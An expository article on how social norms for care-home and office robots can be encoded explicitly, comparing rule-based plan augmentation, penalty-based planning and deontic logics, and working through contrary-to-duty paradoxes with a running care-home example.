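# Explicit representation of social norms for social robots: logic-based encodings, their limits, and learned alternatives

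## Social norms, and what makes a representation of them explicit

A social robot works among people and deals with them directly, for instance by carrying meals in a hospital or reminding a care-home resident to drink. People expect many of the same things from it as from each other, such as waiting its turn, keeping a reasonable distance and apologising when it gets in the way. Expectations of this kind are social norms, and engineers have two broad ways of making a robot meet them. They can write the norms down, usually in some form of logic, and have the robot consult them when it plans what to do. Or they can train a model on examples of acceptable conduct, so that the norms shape the robot's behaviour without being stated anywhere. Some systems combine the two. Comparing these approaches requires a definition of a social norm and a way to tell whether a robot represents one explicitly.

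### Norms, habits, values and laws

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context. The instruction counts as a norm only if enough members of a community follow it ("prevalence") and demand that other members follow it ("normative demand").

People demand that others follow norms, which distinguishes norms from behavior that is merely common. Many people put milk in their coffee but don't insist that others do, so Malle and colleagues count it as a widespread preference. Queueing to order the coffee is a norm because people expect it of each other. Habits are not norms for a similar reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect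 others to do it. Values such as fairness and dignity are too broad to be norms, because they matter across a huge range of situations and don't specify what to do in a particular one. In a care home, for example, the norm "knock before you go in" serves the value "respect the residents' dignity".

Laws resemble social norms more closely. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) describes a legal norm as an explicit, mandatory rule that the state lays down, specifying when it applies, whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it. Social norms are often unspoken and much less specific, and usually nobody can tell when they began. There is also no simple procedure for amending them, whereas a legislature can amend a law. A programmer encoding a law can start from its text, but the norm about knocking has no official wording, so whoever puts it into a robot has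 to draft it. Whether anyone can draft such norms completely is disputed.

Researchers disagree about whether social norms depend on sanctions. Bicchieri ties norms closely to sanctions, including internal ones such as guilt, and doubts that norms could exist without any. Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of the definition because a community might never have needed them to uphold a particular norm. The looser definition suits robots better, because residents may put up with a rude robot for months without doing anything it could register as a penalty, even though it is breaking a norm.

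In Bicchieri's own theory, people prefer to conform to a social norm provided that they hold two expectations. An empirical expectation is the belief that others will follow the norm, and a normative expectation is the belief that others think people ought to follow it. These correspond to prevalence and demand, except that expectations can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A robot that learns its norms by asking the staff will also pick up such errors.

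### A robot in a care home

One invented example will make the rest concrete. A robot in a care home brings drinks, carries laundry and passes on messages, and it has five norms to observe:

- **N1:** Knock before entering a resident's room.
- **N2:** Do not enter uninvited.
- **N3:** If you have entered uninvited, apologise and leave.
- **N4:** If the resident calls for help, enter at once.
- **N5:** Keep a polite distance when speaking.

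N5 belongs with the other norms, though it may seem like mere manners beside them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists how close to stand to someone while talking as a standard case of a norm, alongside rules against theft. A care home is also a favourable setting for the engineer. Malle and colleagues give a nursing-home robot as an example of a machine with a limited number of contexts to recognise, so designers can supply it with reliable signs of which context it is in.

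### Six properties to measure a formalism against

Malle and colleagues list six properties of human norms and turn each into a requirement for artificial agents. A formalism for social norms can be judged by how many of the six properties it can represent.

Norms can be prescriptions, prohibitions or permissions, and each type affects a planner differently. A prescription creates a goal, so a call for help (N4) gives the robot a new task. A prohibition such as N2 only restricts how the robot pursues its goals. A permission confirms that a goal the robot already has is acceptable.

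Norms also depend on context. In preliminary research that Malle and colleagues cite, people named the prescriptions that applied to everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of those norms applied to one scene only. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) reports a fuller study. It analyses answers from 119 people, who looked at pictures of everyday scenes and typed what one is supposed to do, allowed to do, or not allowed to do there. Among the ten most frequently named norms of each type for each of eight scenes, 87.5% of prescriptions and 82.5% of permissions belonged to a single scene, compared with only 48.8% of prohibitions.

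The early figure is roughly right for prescriptions but badly wrong for prohibitions. Even for prescriptions it is probably too high. In the second experiment of their 2021 paper, Malle and colleagues gave people ready-made actions to accept or reject, and participants accepted about half of the prescriptions that the researchers had borrowed from other scenes. The eight scenes, which included a cave, a library and a public restroom, were also very different from each other. A care home's bedrooms, lounge and dining room have more in common, so their norms probably overlap more.

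In the second experiment, people recognised a scene's own prescriptions faster than ones borrowed from other scenes, in about 1.09 seconds against 1.33, but prohibitions showed no such advantage. The researchers' explanation is that a scene brings to mind what one should do there, while a prohibition comes to mind only when somebody considers the forbidden act. If that is right, a robot could likewise load N1 on reaching a bedroom door and check N2 whenever a plan takes it through one. Checking every possible action against every norm is impractical, since Malle and colleagues warn that the amount of computation could grow explosively.

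Prevalence is the third property. For the eight norms that people named most often in a scene, the 2019 paper reports prevalence from 94% for the top norm down to 21% for the eighth. These figures appear to be agreement rates, which the 2021 study defines as the share of participants who came up with a norm unprompted. If so, about a fifth of participants thought of the eighth norm, and the figure doesn't measure how many people obey it. The second experiment supports this reading, because people accepted 95% of a scene's own prescriptions when they only had to say yes or no. A robot that treated 21% as the rate of compliance would mistake many widely accepted norms for optional ones.

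Demand, the fourth property, comes in degrees. English phrases for it range from "it is suggested" to "it is required" for prescriptions, and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" for prohibitions. In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, Malle reports four studies in which people consistently distinguished such degrees and agreed about them. Demand and prevalence usually rise together, but while a norm is dying out, people may go on insisting on it after most have stopped following it. A representation therefore needs to record the two separately, and some proposals use numbers to do so.

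The grades become useful when norms conflict, which is the fifth property. Malle and colleagues define a conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm, and they hold that the agent should then violate the norm with the weaker demand. If a resident cries out behind a closed door, the robot faces such a conflict, because entering violates N1 and N2 and waiting violates N4. Almost anyone would enter without hesitating, but the robot can reach that decision only if something in its representation marks N4 as the stronger norm.

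The last property, structure, is the least well supported of the six. The norms of a context may form a network, with strong or widely shared norms at the core and weaker ones at the edge. The 2021 study found that people tended to name widely shared norms earlier, but the correlation was modest (0.26 in magnitude), and Malle and colleagues concede that they have no direct evidence of a network. On current evidence, a formalism loses little by storing norms as a flat list.

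### What "explicit" means

A representation of a norm is explicit if it meets three conditions. A person can read the norm from a stored item. A person can change or delete that item without altering the other norms. The robot, or someone checking the robot, can draw conclusions by combining the item with facts and other norms.

Suppose N1 is stored as a line in a file: "If the robot is about to enter a resident's room, it must knock." The manager can read the line. If one resident is hard of hearing and asks for a flashing light instead, a technician can add an exception for that room without changing N2 to N5. The line and the fact that the robot is about to enter room 12 together imply that the robot must knock there.

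Now suppose the engineers put the norm into the planner as a penalty. The planner adds up the costs of each possible plan and picks the cheapest. Entering without knocking costs 50 points, and every second of delay costs 2. Knocking and waiting for an answer takes ten seconds, or 20 points, so the robot knocks. Then the kitchen complains about cold meals, and someone raises the price of delay to 6 points a second. Waiting now costs 60, and the robot walks straight in. No one has touched the norm, and yet it has stopped working. The penalty does poorly on the other two tests as well. A reader of the code sees a number and cannot tell whether it protects the resident's privacy or the paint on the door, and the planner can compare totals but cannot derive that the robot ought to have knocked. (Attaching a cost to a stored rule is a different arrangement, because the rule stays readable and the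 number only ranks it against others.)

A trained policy is even further from a stored rule. A policy is a function from what the robot senses to what it does next, and training sets its many numerical parameters. A robot with such a policy may knock at every door for a year, but no parameter holds N1. An engineer who wants to change the knocking has to train the policy again and then check that nothing else has changed. Malle and colleagues raise this objection against agents that learn only how to behave. Such an agent can indicate that an action is the best one in this context, but the standard behind "best" could be a norm, a desire, a habit or just a convenient way to move. The agent also cannot detect a conflict between norms, because it has no norms to compare. By their definition, it does not even comply with N1, since compliance requires following an instruction because others follow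 and demand it.

In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson distinguishes explainability, the degree to which a model can provide readable justifications for its output, from inspectability, the degree to which people can examine its internal state and find the true path from input to output. Reading a norm off a robot's representation requires inspectability, so a fluent explanation is not enough to show that the norm is explicit. A robot that knocks and then produces the sentence "I knocked out of respect for your privacy" has given a justification, but that sentence may have played no part in making it knock.

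None of this assumes that human minds contain stored rules. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about that, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents sentence-like rules in the head as one of several competing accounts. Others include stored maps of the rewards in different environments and patterns of interaction that no individual mind represents. The case for explicit norms in robots is that people can read them, correct them and argue from them. Explicit norms do not guarantee good conduct, because a robot with a perfect copy of N1 still has to recognise a resident's room when it comes to one.

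### A little logic

A proposition is a sentence that is either true or false, such as "the resident calls for help". Logicians write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", and → for "if … then" to build larger propositions from simpler ones. A set of propositions entails another proposition when the other must be true if all of them are true. For example, "if the resident calls, the light comes on" and "the resident calls" together entail "the light comes on".

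Norms need additional operators, because what ought to happen often does not. Deontic logic supplies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes the field as the study of what notions such as "obligatory" and "permissible" contribute to what follows from what. O(knock) means that knocking is obligatory, P(knock) that it is permitted and F(knock) that it is forbidden. Forbidding an act amounts to making its omission obligatory, so F(enter) is equivalent to O(¬enter). O(knock) does not entail that the robot knocks, so the robot can fail to meet the obligation and someone can notice the failure.

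Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, write norms in this way, with context conditions on the left and an operator applied to an action or state on the right. In their library example, being in the library implies that quiet is obligatory and yelling forbidden, and each norm carries an interval for how well the evidence supports it. Without the intervals, the care-home norms come out like this:

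- **N1:** about_to_enter → O(knock)
- **N2:** ¬invited → F(enter)
- **N3:** entered ∧ ¬invited → O(apologise ∧ leave)
- **N4:** calls_for_help → O(enter)
- **N5:** speaking → O(keep_polite_distance)

The notation lets a program find clashes between norms before the robot moves. If nobody has invited the robot in and the resident calls for help, N2 entails F(enter) and N4 entails O(enter). The arrow is a weak point because, in ordinary logic, an "if … then" sentence is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if the resident is on the moon, the robot must sing" counts as true of every care home. Malle and colleagues mention an alternative without the arrow, in which the operator relates an action directly to a context, as in O(knock, about_to_enter).

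The norms themselves also have gaps. N1 no longer includes the word "before", so it does not specify the order of knocking and entering. N3 applies only to a robot that has already broken N2. N2 does not specify whether an open door counts as an invitation, and keep_polite_distance does not give a distance in centimetres.

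## Norms as rules that add social actions to a plan

A formula such as about_to_enter → O(knock) affects a robot's behavior only if a program applies it. *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*, which Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2015, describes an early program that does this without changing the planner. The program takes the finished plan and adds a greeting or a word of thanks wherever a norm requires one. Carlucci and colleagues object that in most earlier systems, programmers wrote the norms into the same specification as the task, so they had to write them again for each new task.

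### Three separate parts

A norm in this system is a pair (φ, a). The first member is a condition in propositional logic, and the second is a social action, such as greeting someone. When φ is true, the robot must do a. The published list has eleven norms, including these:

- (meet_person, greet)
- (need_help ∧ ¬person_close, approach)
- (approach_person, explain_approach)
- (need_help ∧ person_close, say_please)
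- (received_help, thank)
- (crowded, stop)

The pairs simplify an older format from research on multi-agent systems, in which the second member can be any proposition ψ. In that format, if φ is true, ψ is mandatory and ¬ψ is forbidden. Carlucci and colleagues replaced ψ with an action. They chose a simple format because their robot's interactions with people are short.

The norms form a set S. Printers, doors and corridors appear only in a separate domain description, D, which contains the map, the available actions, and each action's preconditions and effects. Carlucci and colleagues wrote D in answer set programming (ASP), a form of logic programming that can also generate plans, though they say another planning language would work.

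S and D use different words. The norms refer to needing help, whereas the domain description has actions such as going to the printer. A third part, M, connects the two vocabularies with lines of five kinds:

- α ⇒ p: whenever α is true, p is true. For example, many_people ⇒ crowded.
- before(d) ⇒ α: α is true just before action d.
- after(d) ⇒ α: α is true just after action d.
- during(d) ⇒ α: α is true while the robot performs d.
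- conflict(d, a): the robot cannot do d and the social action a together.

An engineer who moves the robot to a new building rewrites D and much of M but keeps S. How far S carries over is unknown, because Carlucci and colleagues tested it on one task in one building and left other scenarios to future work. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, develop another way to keep norms separate from the domain, using institutions.

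### The printer task, step by step

The robot's job is to collect papers from a printer and deliver them behind a closed door. It has no arms, so people have to load the papers and open the door. D includes these as human actions, marked with an H, and the ASP planner returns a plan of five steps:

gotoPrinter, H_loadPaper, gotoDoor, H_openDoor, passDoor

The program first turns this list into a Petri net plan. A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions. Tokens in the places mark the current state, and each transition moves tokens from one place to another when some event occurs. *Petri Net Plans* (Ziparo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2008) gives an ordinary action one place each for starting, running and finishing, and its transitions can carry conditions that the robot checks while carrying out the plan.

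Next, the program puts all five actions in a queue and takes them out one at a time. For each action, it looks up the matching lines in M and checks whether they satisfy any norm's condition. If they do, it inserts that norm's social action into the plan and adds it to the queue, since a social action can trigger further norms.

For the action H_loadPaper, M contains the line before(H_loadPaper) ⇒ need_help. The norm about approaching requires need_help ∧ ¬person_close, meaning that help is needed and nobody is close. M supplies ¬person_close as a default assumption for actions that involve a human, so the condition is true and the program inserts "approach" before the loading. M also contains after(H_loadPaper) ⇒ received_help, which makes the condition for thanking true, so the program inserts "thank" after the loading.

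When "approach" comes out of the queue, it sets off more insertions. After an approach a person is close, and M treats being close to someone as meeting them, so the robot must greet. Because it still needs help, it must also say please and explain why it is asking. The program inserts these three by going through S backwards and placing each action directly after the approach, which leaves them in the order of the list: greet, say please, explain. The line during(approach) ⇒ approach_person adds one more action alongside the approach itself, in which the robot explains why it is coming over. The first half of the plan now reads:

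gotoPrinter, approach (while explaining the approach), greet, say please, explain the reason, H_loadPaper, thank

A robot cannot execute H_loadPaper, so the program replaces each human action with a template. Two of the same researchers, Nardi and Iocchi, had published the template a year earlier in *Representation and Execution of Social Plans through Human-Robot Collaboration*. In its three stages, the robot prepares by waiting for someone and approaching them, asks for help, and uses its sensors to check that the person has done the job. When it needs the door opened, it says, "Excuse me. I'm not able to open this door, can you help me?" and watches the door with a laser range finder. If the person refuses or a time limit runs out, it tries somebody else. The greeting and the thanks were part of the template in that earlier version, but here they are norms in S, so either can be removed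 without rewriting the template.

The templates add actions that the first pass didn't process, so the program applies the norms a second time. Asking for help involves the action "say", and M contains during(say) ⇒ speak_to_person. Two norms for speaking to a person make the robot face its listener and show the words on its screen while it talks. The queue for this pass holds only the actions that the templates added, so the robot doesn't thank anyone twice.

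Conflict lines instead affect the plan while the robot is carrying it out. M lists gotoDoor and "stop" as conflicting, and a norm requires the robot to stop when the area is crowded, so the program adds an interrupt to gotoDoor. If a crowd gathers, the robot stops, and once the crowd has gone it starts gotoDoor again.

### Seventy runs in a corridor

Carlucci and colleagues ran the task 70 times over three days in their university department, switching norms on and off between runs. They did not recruit anyone. The robot approached people who happened to be walking down the corridor, on the reasoning that volunteers for an experiment would probably do whatever the robot asked. An operator confirmed what each person had said, so that speech-recognition errors would not affect the results, and sorted the runs into four outcomes:

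| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The robot completed the task with human help | 42% |
| The person was willing to help, but the task failed | 6% |
| The person answered that they were not willing to help | 10% |
| The person did not answer the robot | 42% |

About five in six of the people who answered the robot were willing to help. The robot's main difficulty was getting a reply, and a greeting or an explanation might plausibly make a difference there. However, the paper gives only combined totals for all the norm settings, so readers cannot compare the polite robot with the curt one. Carlucci and colleagues state that their results do not allow an assessment of whether the norms were effective. They aimed to show that the system could easily produce different social behaviours, and 70 runs with varying norms are reasonable evidence of that.

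They also measured how much the norms enlarged the plan, which grew from 12 actions to 34 and from 37 places to 123. The initial 12 actions exceed the planner's five steps, presumably because they already include the templates. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that writing and maintaining such a plan by hand would be impractical. Their argument is stronger for maintenance than for writing, because a patient programmer could draw a net with 34 actions once but would have to redraw it for every combination of norms that someone wanted to try.

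### The care-home norms in this format

The system does well on the first two conditions for explicitness. Anyone can read the list, and a technician can stop the greetings by deleting the line about greeting, without changing the other norms. Reasoning with the norms is more limited. The program can work out when a norm's condition holds, but the pairs contain no operator for obligation. If the robot's speaker breaks and it never says thank you, the program cannot conclude that the robot ought to have said it.

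Thanking people for help suits the format well because help has a clear end and the thanks follow at once. The plan also reaches the "thank" step only after the template has finished, by which point the robot has checked that the person did the job.

N1 (knock before entering) is almost as easy to encode. It becomes (about_to_enter, knock), with the line before(enter_room) ⇒ about_to_enter in M. This restores the order of knocking and entering, which the plain logical version had lost. N5 (keep a polite distance when speaking) becomes (speak_to_person, keep_distance), so the robot keeps its distance for as long as it talks. The programmer who writes the keep_distance action sets the distance in centimetres.

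N2 (do not enter uninvited) is harder to encode, because a pair can only add an action and N2 forbids one. A technician could imitate the prohibition with the pair (¬invited, wait) and a line that makes waiting conflict with entering. The robot would then wait at the door until someone invited it in. But the program applies norms only after planning, so the planner has already chosen to go through that door. If the resident is out for the afternoon, the robot waits all afternoon with the laundry, although it could have left the basket outside. The pair has no place for a deadline after which the robot may give up. It also has no place for the timing requirement in N4, which says that the robot must enter "at once".

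The result is stranger for N3, which requires a robot that has entered uninvited to apologise and leave. Suppose the technician writes (entered ∧ ¬invited, apologise_and_leave) and marks it as conflicting with serving a drink. When the robot detects that it entered uninvited, it apologises and leaves the room. The interrupt condition is then false, so the plan returns to the start of the interrupted action and the robot begins serving the drink in the corridor. The pair also does not record that N3 is a response to breaking N2, and expressing that relation requires the deontic operators.

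Because the norms have no strengths, N4 (enter at once if the resident calls for help) can conflict with N2. When a resident calls from behind a closed door, N4 adds "enter" and the imitation of N2 interrupts it with "wait". Reordering the list does not help, because the order only sets the sequence of actions that the robot can do one after another. The technician has to change the condition of N2 to ¬invited ∧ ¬calls_for_help, and then change it again for fire alarms. Each new emergency requires editing a norm about privacy, so the norms are less independent than they look.

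The format cannot express permissions, because a permission such as "the robot may use the residents' lift" adds no action to any plan.

The program may also never finish. Suppose the manager wants the robot to go up to people before speaking to them, instead of calling across the lounge. The technician adds a norm that requires an approach before any speech. The list already requires the robot to explain itself during an approach, and explaining is speech. So each approach adds an explanation, which adds another approach, and the queue never empties. Both norms are sensible, and a person would follow them without trouble. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that cyclic specifications can keep the algorithm from terminating. They say a program could detect the cycles, but they assume there are none.

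*Handling robot sociality*, by Ribino, Lodato and Infantino, presents a later format that fills some of these gaps and tests it on a simulated humanoid robot. Each norm states whom it applies to, which social value it serves and whether an act is desirable, undesirable or indifferent, so N2 can mark entering as undesirable. "Indifferent" comes close to a permission, but the program translates it into the goal "enter or do not enter", which is always true and changes nothing. The format still does not resolve conflicts between norms. When several norms that serve the same value apply at once, the program joins their goals with "and", so if N2 and N4 both served the resident's wellbeing, the robot would have to enter and not enter.

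Ribino and colleagues do include time limits, but only on what the robot expects to happen after it has followed a norm. Each time an expectation fails, a counter drops, and at zero the robot stops pursuing the social value behind the norm. A robot that expected thanks for its courtesy could therefore eventually stop being polite, which would be unsuitable in a care home.

### Norms as penalties in the planner

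The Human Aware Task Planner (HATP), which a group in Toulouse developed before the Rome system, brings norms in while the robot is still choosing a plan. It is a hierarchical planner, meaning that it breaks a large task into smaller ones with recipes that a programmer has supplied. In the version that Montreuil, Clodic and Alami, in *Planning Human Centered Robot Activities*, describe, a social rule is a pair of a different kind: a description of something undesirable, and a penalty that depends on the context. The planner gives each plan P a score and looks for a low one:

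S(P) = (sum of the costs of all actions in P) + (sum of the penalties for all social rules that P violates)

There are six kinds of rule. One describes bad states, such as the robot holding food and a cleaning product at the same time. Two describe undesirable sequences of actions and poor ways to break down a task. The other three penalise plans that divide the effort unfairly, require too much synchronisation between human and robot, or are too complicated to explain.

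Montreuil and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simulated man, Bob, who wants a drink on his sofa. The glass is in a closed cupboard and the bottle is on the table. An established planner that considered only action costs had 30 seconds to search, and in its best plan the robot put the bottle on the sofa for Bob to pick up. HATP penalized leaving a bottle on the sofa and making a person pick up what the robot had just put down. It explored every possibility in about 16.5 seconds and found a plan in which Bob took care of the glass while the robot did almost all the work of bringing the bottle. The example shows that penalties can change who does what, which adding courtesies to a finished plan could not do, but a single simulation cannot show that people prefer such plans. Alili, Alami and Montreuil, in *A Task Planner for an Autonomous Social Robot*, later demonstrated HATP on a real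 robot working with a human partner.

This helps with N2, because a planner with a penalty for being in a room uninvited could leave the laundry outside. Penalties also let norms differ in strength, so the penalty for ignoring a call for help can be much larger than the one for intruding. The rules stay readable, too. But the planner adds their penalties to its ordinary ones, such as the penalty for delay, so a large enough delay penalty can still outweigh them, as in the case of the cold meals.

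Carlucci and colleagues object that HATP's social rules, although stored separately from the task, still depend on the domain. The criticism fits the rule about bottles on sofas, which would mean nothing in an office without either, but it fits the rule about sharing effort less well, since that rule mentions no particular object. Lallement, de Silva and Alami (2014), in *HATP*, describe a later version with several such general rules, including one against plans that leave someone waiting for long. That version finds plans first, then uses the rules to filter out unsuitable ones. In both versions, the planner can choose only among plans that its recipes produce, so the robot says thank you only if a programmer has put thanking into a recipe. The Rome system adds the thanks without changing the recipes.

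Members of the two groups later combined HATP with Petri net plans in *Dealing with On-Line Human-Robot Negotiations in Hierarchical Agent-Based Task Planner* (Sebastiani, Lallement and colleagues, 2017). Their system handles facts that the robot can learn only on the spot, such as which of two jobs a person would rather do. They argue that a robot that guesses and then replans when wrong may behave in socially unacceptable ways. HATP instead makes a separate plan for each possible answer, and the system translates the plans into Petri nets and merges them. Where the plans diverge, it inserts a question or another check, whose result selects the branch.

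Whether a resident has invited the robot in is a fact of this kind. The robot would enter and serve the drink in one plan and leave it outside in the other. In the merged plan, it would knock, ask, and do whichever fits the reply. But the number of plans doubles with every yes-or-no question, so ten questions require 1,024 plans, and the designer has to make sure that the recipes can produce them all.

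## Obligation, permission and what is owed after a breach

The lists of pairs in the Rome system could not record that N3 responds to a breach of N2, or that a robot with a broken speaker ought to have said thank you. Deontic logic can express both. Its best-known version, standard deontic logic (SDL), represents a breach easily but fails when the robot has to work out what it owes the resident afterwards.

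### Acceptable worlds

SDL starts from possible worlds, each of which is a complete way that things could be. In one world the robot waits at the door of room 12, and in another it walks in. From the standpoint of any world i, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory at i holds in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the operators in these terms:

- O(p) is true at i if p holds in every world that is acceptable from i.
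- P(p) is true at i if p holds in at least one of those worlds.
- F(p) is true at i if p holds in none of them.

P(p) is therefore short for ¬O(¬p), and F(p) for O(¬p). SDL also assumes that every world has at least one acceptable world, a condition called seriality.

A program can reason with axioms instead of worlds. SDL contains ordinary propositional logic, a rule that whatever logic alone can prove is obligatory, and two axioms:

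- **K:** O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is too, then so is its "then" part.
- **D:** O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

D follows from seriality, which guarantees at least one acceptable world. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would hold in that world, which is impossible.

Let e stand for "the robot enters uninvited". N2 becomes O(¬e), which means the robot stays out in every acceptable world. The actual world need not be acceptable, so O(¬e) and e can both be true, and together they represent a breach. Similarly, O(thank) ∧ ¬thank describes the robot with the broken speaker.

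D makes any conflict between norms a contradiction in SDL, including the one between N2 and N4 over a call for help. Defeasible rules, which give way to exceptions, are the usual remedy. SDL also cannot represent an act as one that nobody has ruled on, because it classes every act as obligatory, forbidden or optional. If the manager has never considered whether the robot may use the residents' lift, SDL still puts using it into one of these categories, although N1 to N5 don't determine which.

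### Chisholm's paradox at the bedroom door

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man, Jones, who ought to go and help his neighbours and ought, if he goes, to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming, and in fact he doesn't go. The story is coherent, but SDL cannot represent it properly.

The care-home robot gets into the same position if the manager adds one modest norm, that it should not apologise for intrusions it hasn't committed. With a for "the robot apologises", the situation after an intrusion is:

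- O(¬e): the robot ought not to enter uninvited.
- O(¬e → ¬a): it ought to be that if the robot does not enter uninvited, it does not apologise.
- e → O(a): if the robot enters uninvited, it ought to apologise.
- e: the robot enters uninvited.

A contradiction follows in four steps:

1. By K, O(¬e → ¬a) gives O(¬e) → O(¬a).
2. Since O(¬e) is true, O(¬a) follows.
3. Since e is true, e → O(a) gives O(a).
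4. By D, O(a) rules out O(¬a).

In ordinary logic a contradiction entails everything, so the robot could derive any obligation, such as an obligation to sing. Giving up axiom D does not help much, because O(a) and O(¬a) would still make every proposition obligatory in any logic of this family, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out.

O is outside one conditional and inside the other, so an obvious response is to make them match by rewriting the apology norm as O(e → a). This removes the contradiction, but the new sentence follows from N2 alone, so the apology norm becomes redundant. The robot stays out in every acceptable world, which makes "if it enters, it apologises" trivially true there, along with "if it enters, it sings". And when the robot does enter, it cannot derive that it ought to apologise.

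The norm against needless apologies could instead be encoded as ¬e → O(¬a). This formula follows from the fact e, because an ordinary conditional with a false "if" part is true. Logicians reject this encoding as well, since the original sentences seem to be independent of each other. An engineer might accept it, because the robot now derives O(a) after an intrusion and no longer derives O(¬a). But N2 still holds, and SDL combines separate obligations into one, so the robot also derives O(¬e ∧ a), an obligation to stay out and apologise for coming in. Philosophers call this the pragmatic oddity. Once the robot had entered, a planner that looked for a state satisfying all its obligations would never find one.

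James Forrester's 1984 version is even simpler. His example concerns killing someone gently, but a milder one for a care home is "If you enter uninvited, enter quietly." Entering quietly without an invitation entails entering without an invitation. In SDL, an obligation to enter quietly without an invitation therefore implies an obligation to enter without one, which contradicts N2.

These puzzles matter for social robots because much of good manners is repair. A robot that bumps into someone should apologise, one that has come too close should step back, and one that has interrupted should let the other person finish. These are all contrary-to-duty norms, like N3. They will apply often, since even a well-programmed robot will break N2 if it mishears "not now" as "come in". An apology also makes sense only if the robot still represents N2 as a norm it has broken, so the logic cannot erase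 N2 once the robot has entered.

### "Or" in instructions and permissions

Ross's paradox, named after the Danish jurist Alf Ross, is an inference that SDL allows but people would not make. O(p) entails O(p ∨ q) for any q, where ∨ means "or", because "p or q" holds wherever p does. If the robot ought to deliver a letter to room 12, then it also ought to deliver the letter or shred it. This is harmless as long as the robot still takes the original obligation into account, since shredding the letter would break it. It becomes a problem when one program passes derived obligations to another. A scheduler that received only "deliver or shred" might have the letter shredded because the shredder was nearer. Passing on only the stored norms avoids this, but the scheduler then loses useful derived obligations too.

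SDL does not support the conclusion people draw from free-choice permission. If a resident says, "You may leave the laundry on the chair or the bed," a listener would normally understand that either place is fine. But P(chair ∨ bed) is true if the laundry is on the chair in a single acceptable world, even if the bed is forbidden. Adding an axiom that P(p ∨ q) entails both P(p) and P(q) would create a worse problem. Since P(p) already entails P(p ∨ q), any single permission would then imply permission to do everything, and a robot that may knock could also enter uninvited. It is safer to store the resident's sentence as two permissions, P(chair) and P(bed), although the software that interprets speech then has to recognise when "or" offers a choice.

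### Ranking the worlds

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost all deontic logicians now accept that SDL cannot faithfully represent conditionals such as N3. One repair adds a separate dyadic (two-place) operator for conditional obligation, O(a | e), which means that a ought to be the case given e.

Bengt Hansson's semantics of 1969 ranks the worlds from better to worse. O(a | e) is true if a holds in all the best worlds among those in which e holds. An unconditional obligation O(p) is true if p holds in the best worlds overall. For the robot, four kinds of world are enough:

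| Rank | Enters uninvited | Apologises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 (worst) | yes | no |

The robot stays out in the best world, so O(¬e) is true. Among the worlds where it stays out, the best has no apology, so O(¬a | ¬e) is true. Among the worlds where it enters, the best has an apology, so O(a | e) is true. The actual world can be any of the four, so adding the fact e causes no contradiction. The norms are also independent. Swapping ranks 3 and 4 would make O(a | e) false and leave the other two true. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) describes another preference-based logic, with a separate operator for conditionals, in which Chisholm's four sentences are also consistent.

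The drawback appears when the robot is in room 12 and has to act. From e and O(a | e), it cannot conclude O(a), the unconditional obligation to apologise, because O(a) concerns the best worlds overall and in those there is nothing to apologise for. In fact, O(¬a) is still true. Inferring an unconditional obligation from a conditional one and a fact is called factual detachment, and this logic does not support it.

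Many supporters of dyadic logic therefore allow the step when e is settled, meaning that it can no longer be changed. Once the robot has entered uninvited, e is settled. If the ranking then covers only the worlds that are still possible, the robot apologises in the best of them, so O(a) follows. But all the possible worlds now violate N2, so O(¬e) is no longer true. The robot needs a separate record that N2 applied when it entered, which temporal operators can provide.

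A system can go wrong in deciding what to treat as settled. Carmo and Jones (2002) distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones and let an agent's own decisions help determine the actual ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a good objection. Someone who has decided to break a promise would have an actual obligation to apologise but only an ideal obligation to keep the promise, even while there was still time to keep it. A robot built this way could plan a route through an occupied bedroom, treat the intrusion as settled, and prepare its apology when it should be looking for another route.

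### Norms without truth values

SDL assigns truth values to norms, although a norm such as "Knock before you go in" is neither true nor false, only obeyed or broken. Another repair avoids this problem. In *Input/Output Logics*, Makinson and van der Torre (2000) introduced a family of logics that represent a norm as a pair, as the Rome system does, but the second member is a proposition that states what the norm requires.

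The simplest version works in three steps. A program takes the facts and everything that follows from them, collects the requirements of all norms whose conditions are then met, and adds everything that follows from those requirements. In symbols, with G for the norms, A for the facts and Cn for "everything that follows from", the output is

out(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))

In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) describe logic in this role as a "secretarial assistant" to the norms. The facts do not automatically become part of the output, so the robot's entry does not imply that it ought to have entered.

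The care-home norms are (⊤, ¬e), (¬e, ¬a) and (e, a), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. Given the fact e, the output contains ¬e and a, which is the pragmatic oddity again. In versions that also feed outputs back in as inputs, ¬e triggers the norm against needless apologies, so the output contains both a and ¬a. Removing truth values from norms therefore does not solve Chisholm's problem.

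Makinson and van der Torre solve the problem by using only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. Given e, the program must drop (⊤, ¬e), because its requirement contradicts the facts, but it can keep the other two pairs. The output is then a and whatever follows from it, so the robot ought to apologise. The original list still contains N2, and a program can detect the breach by comparing the full output with the facts.

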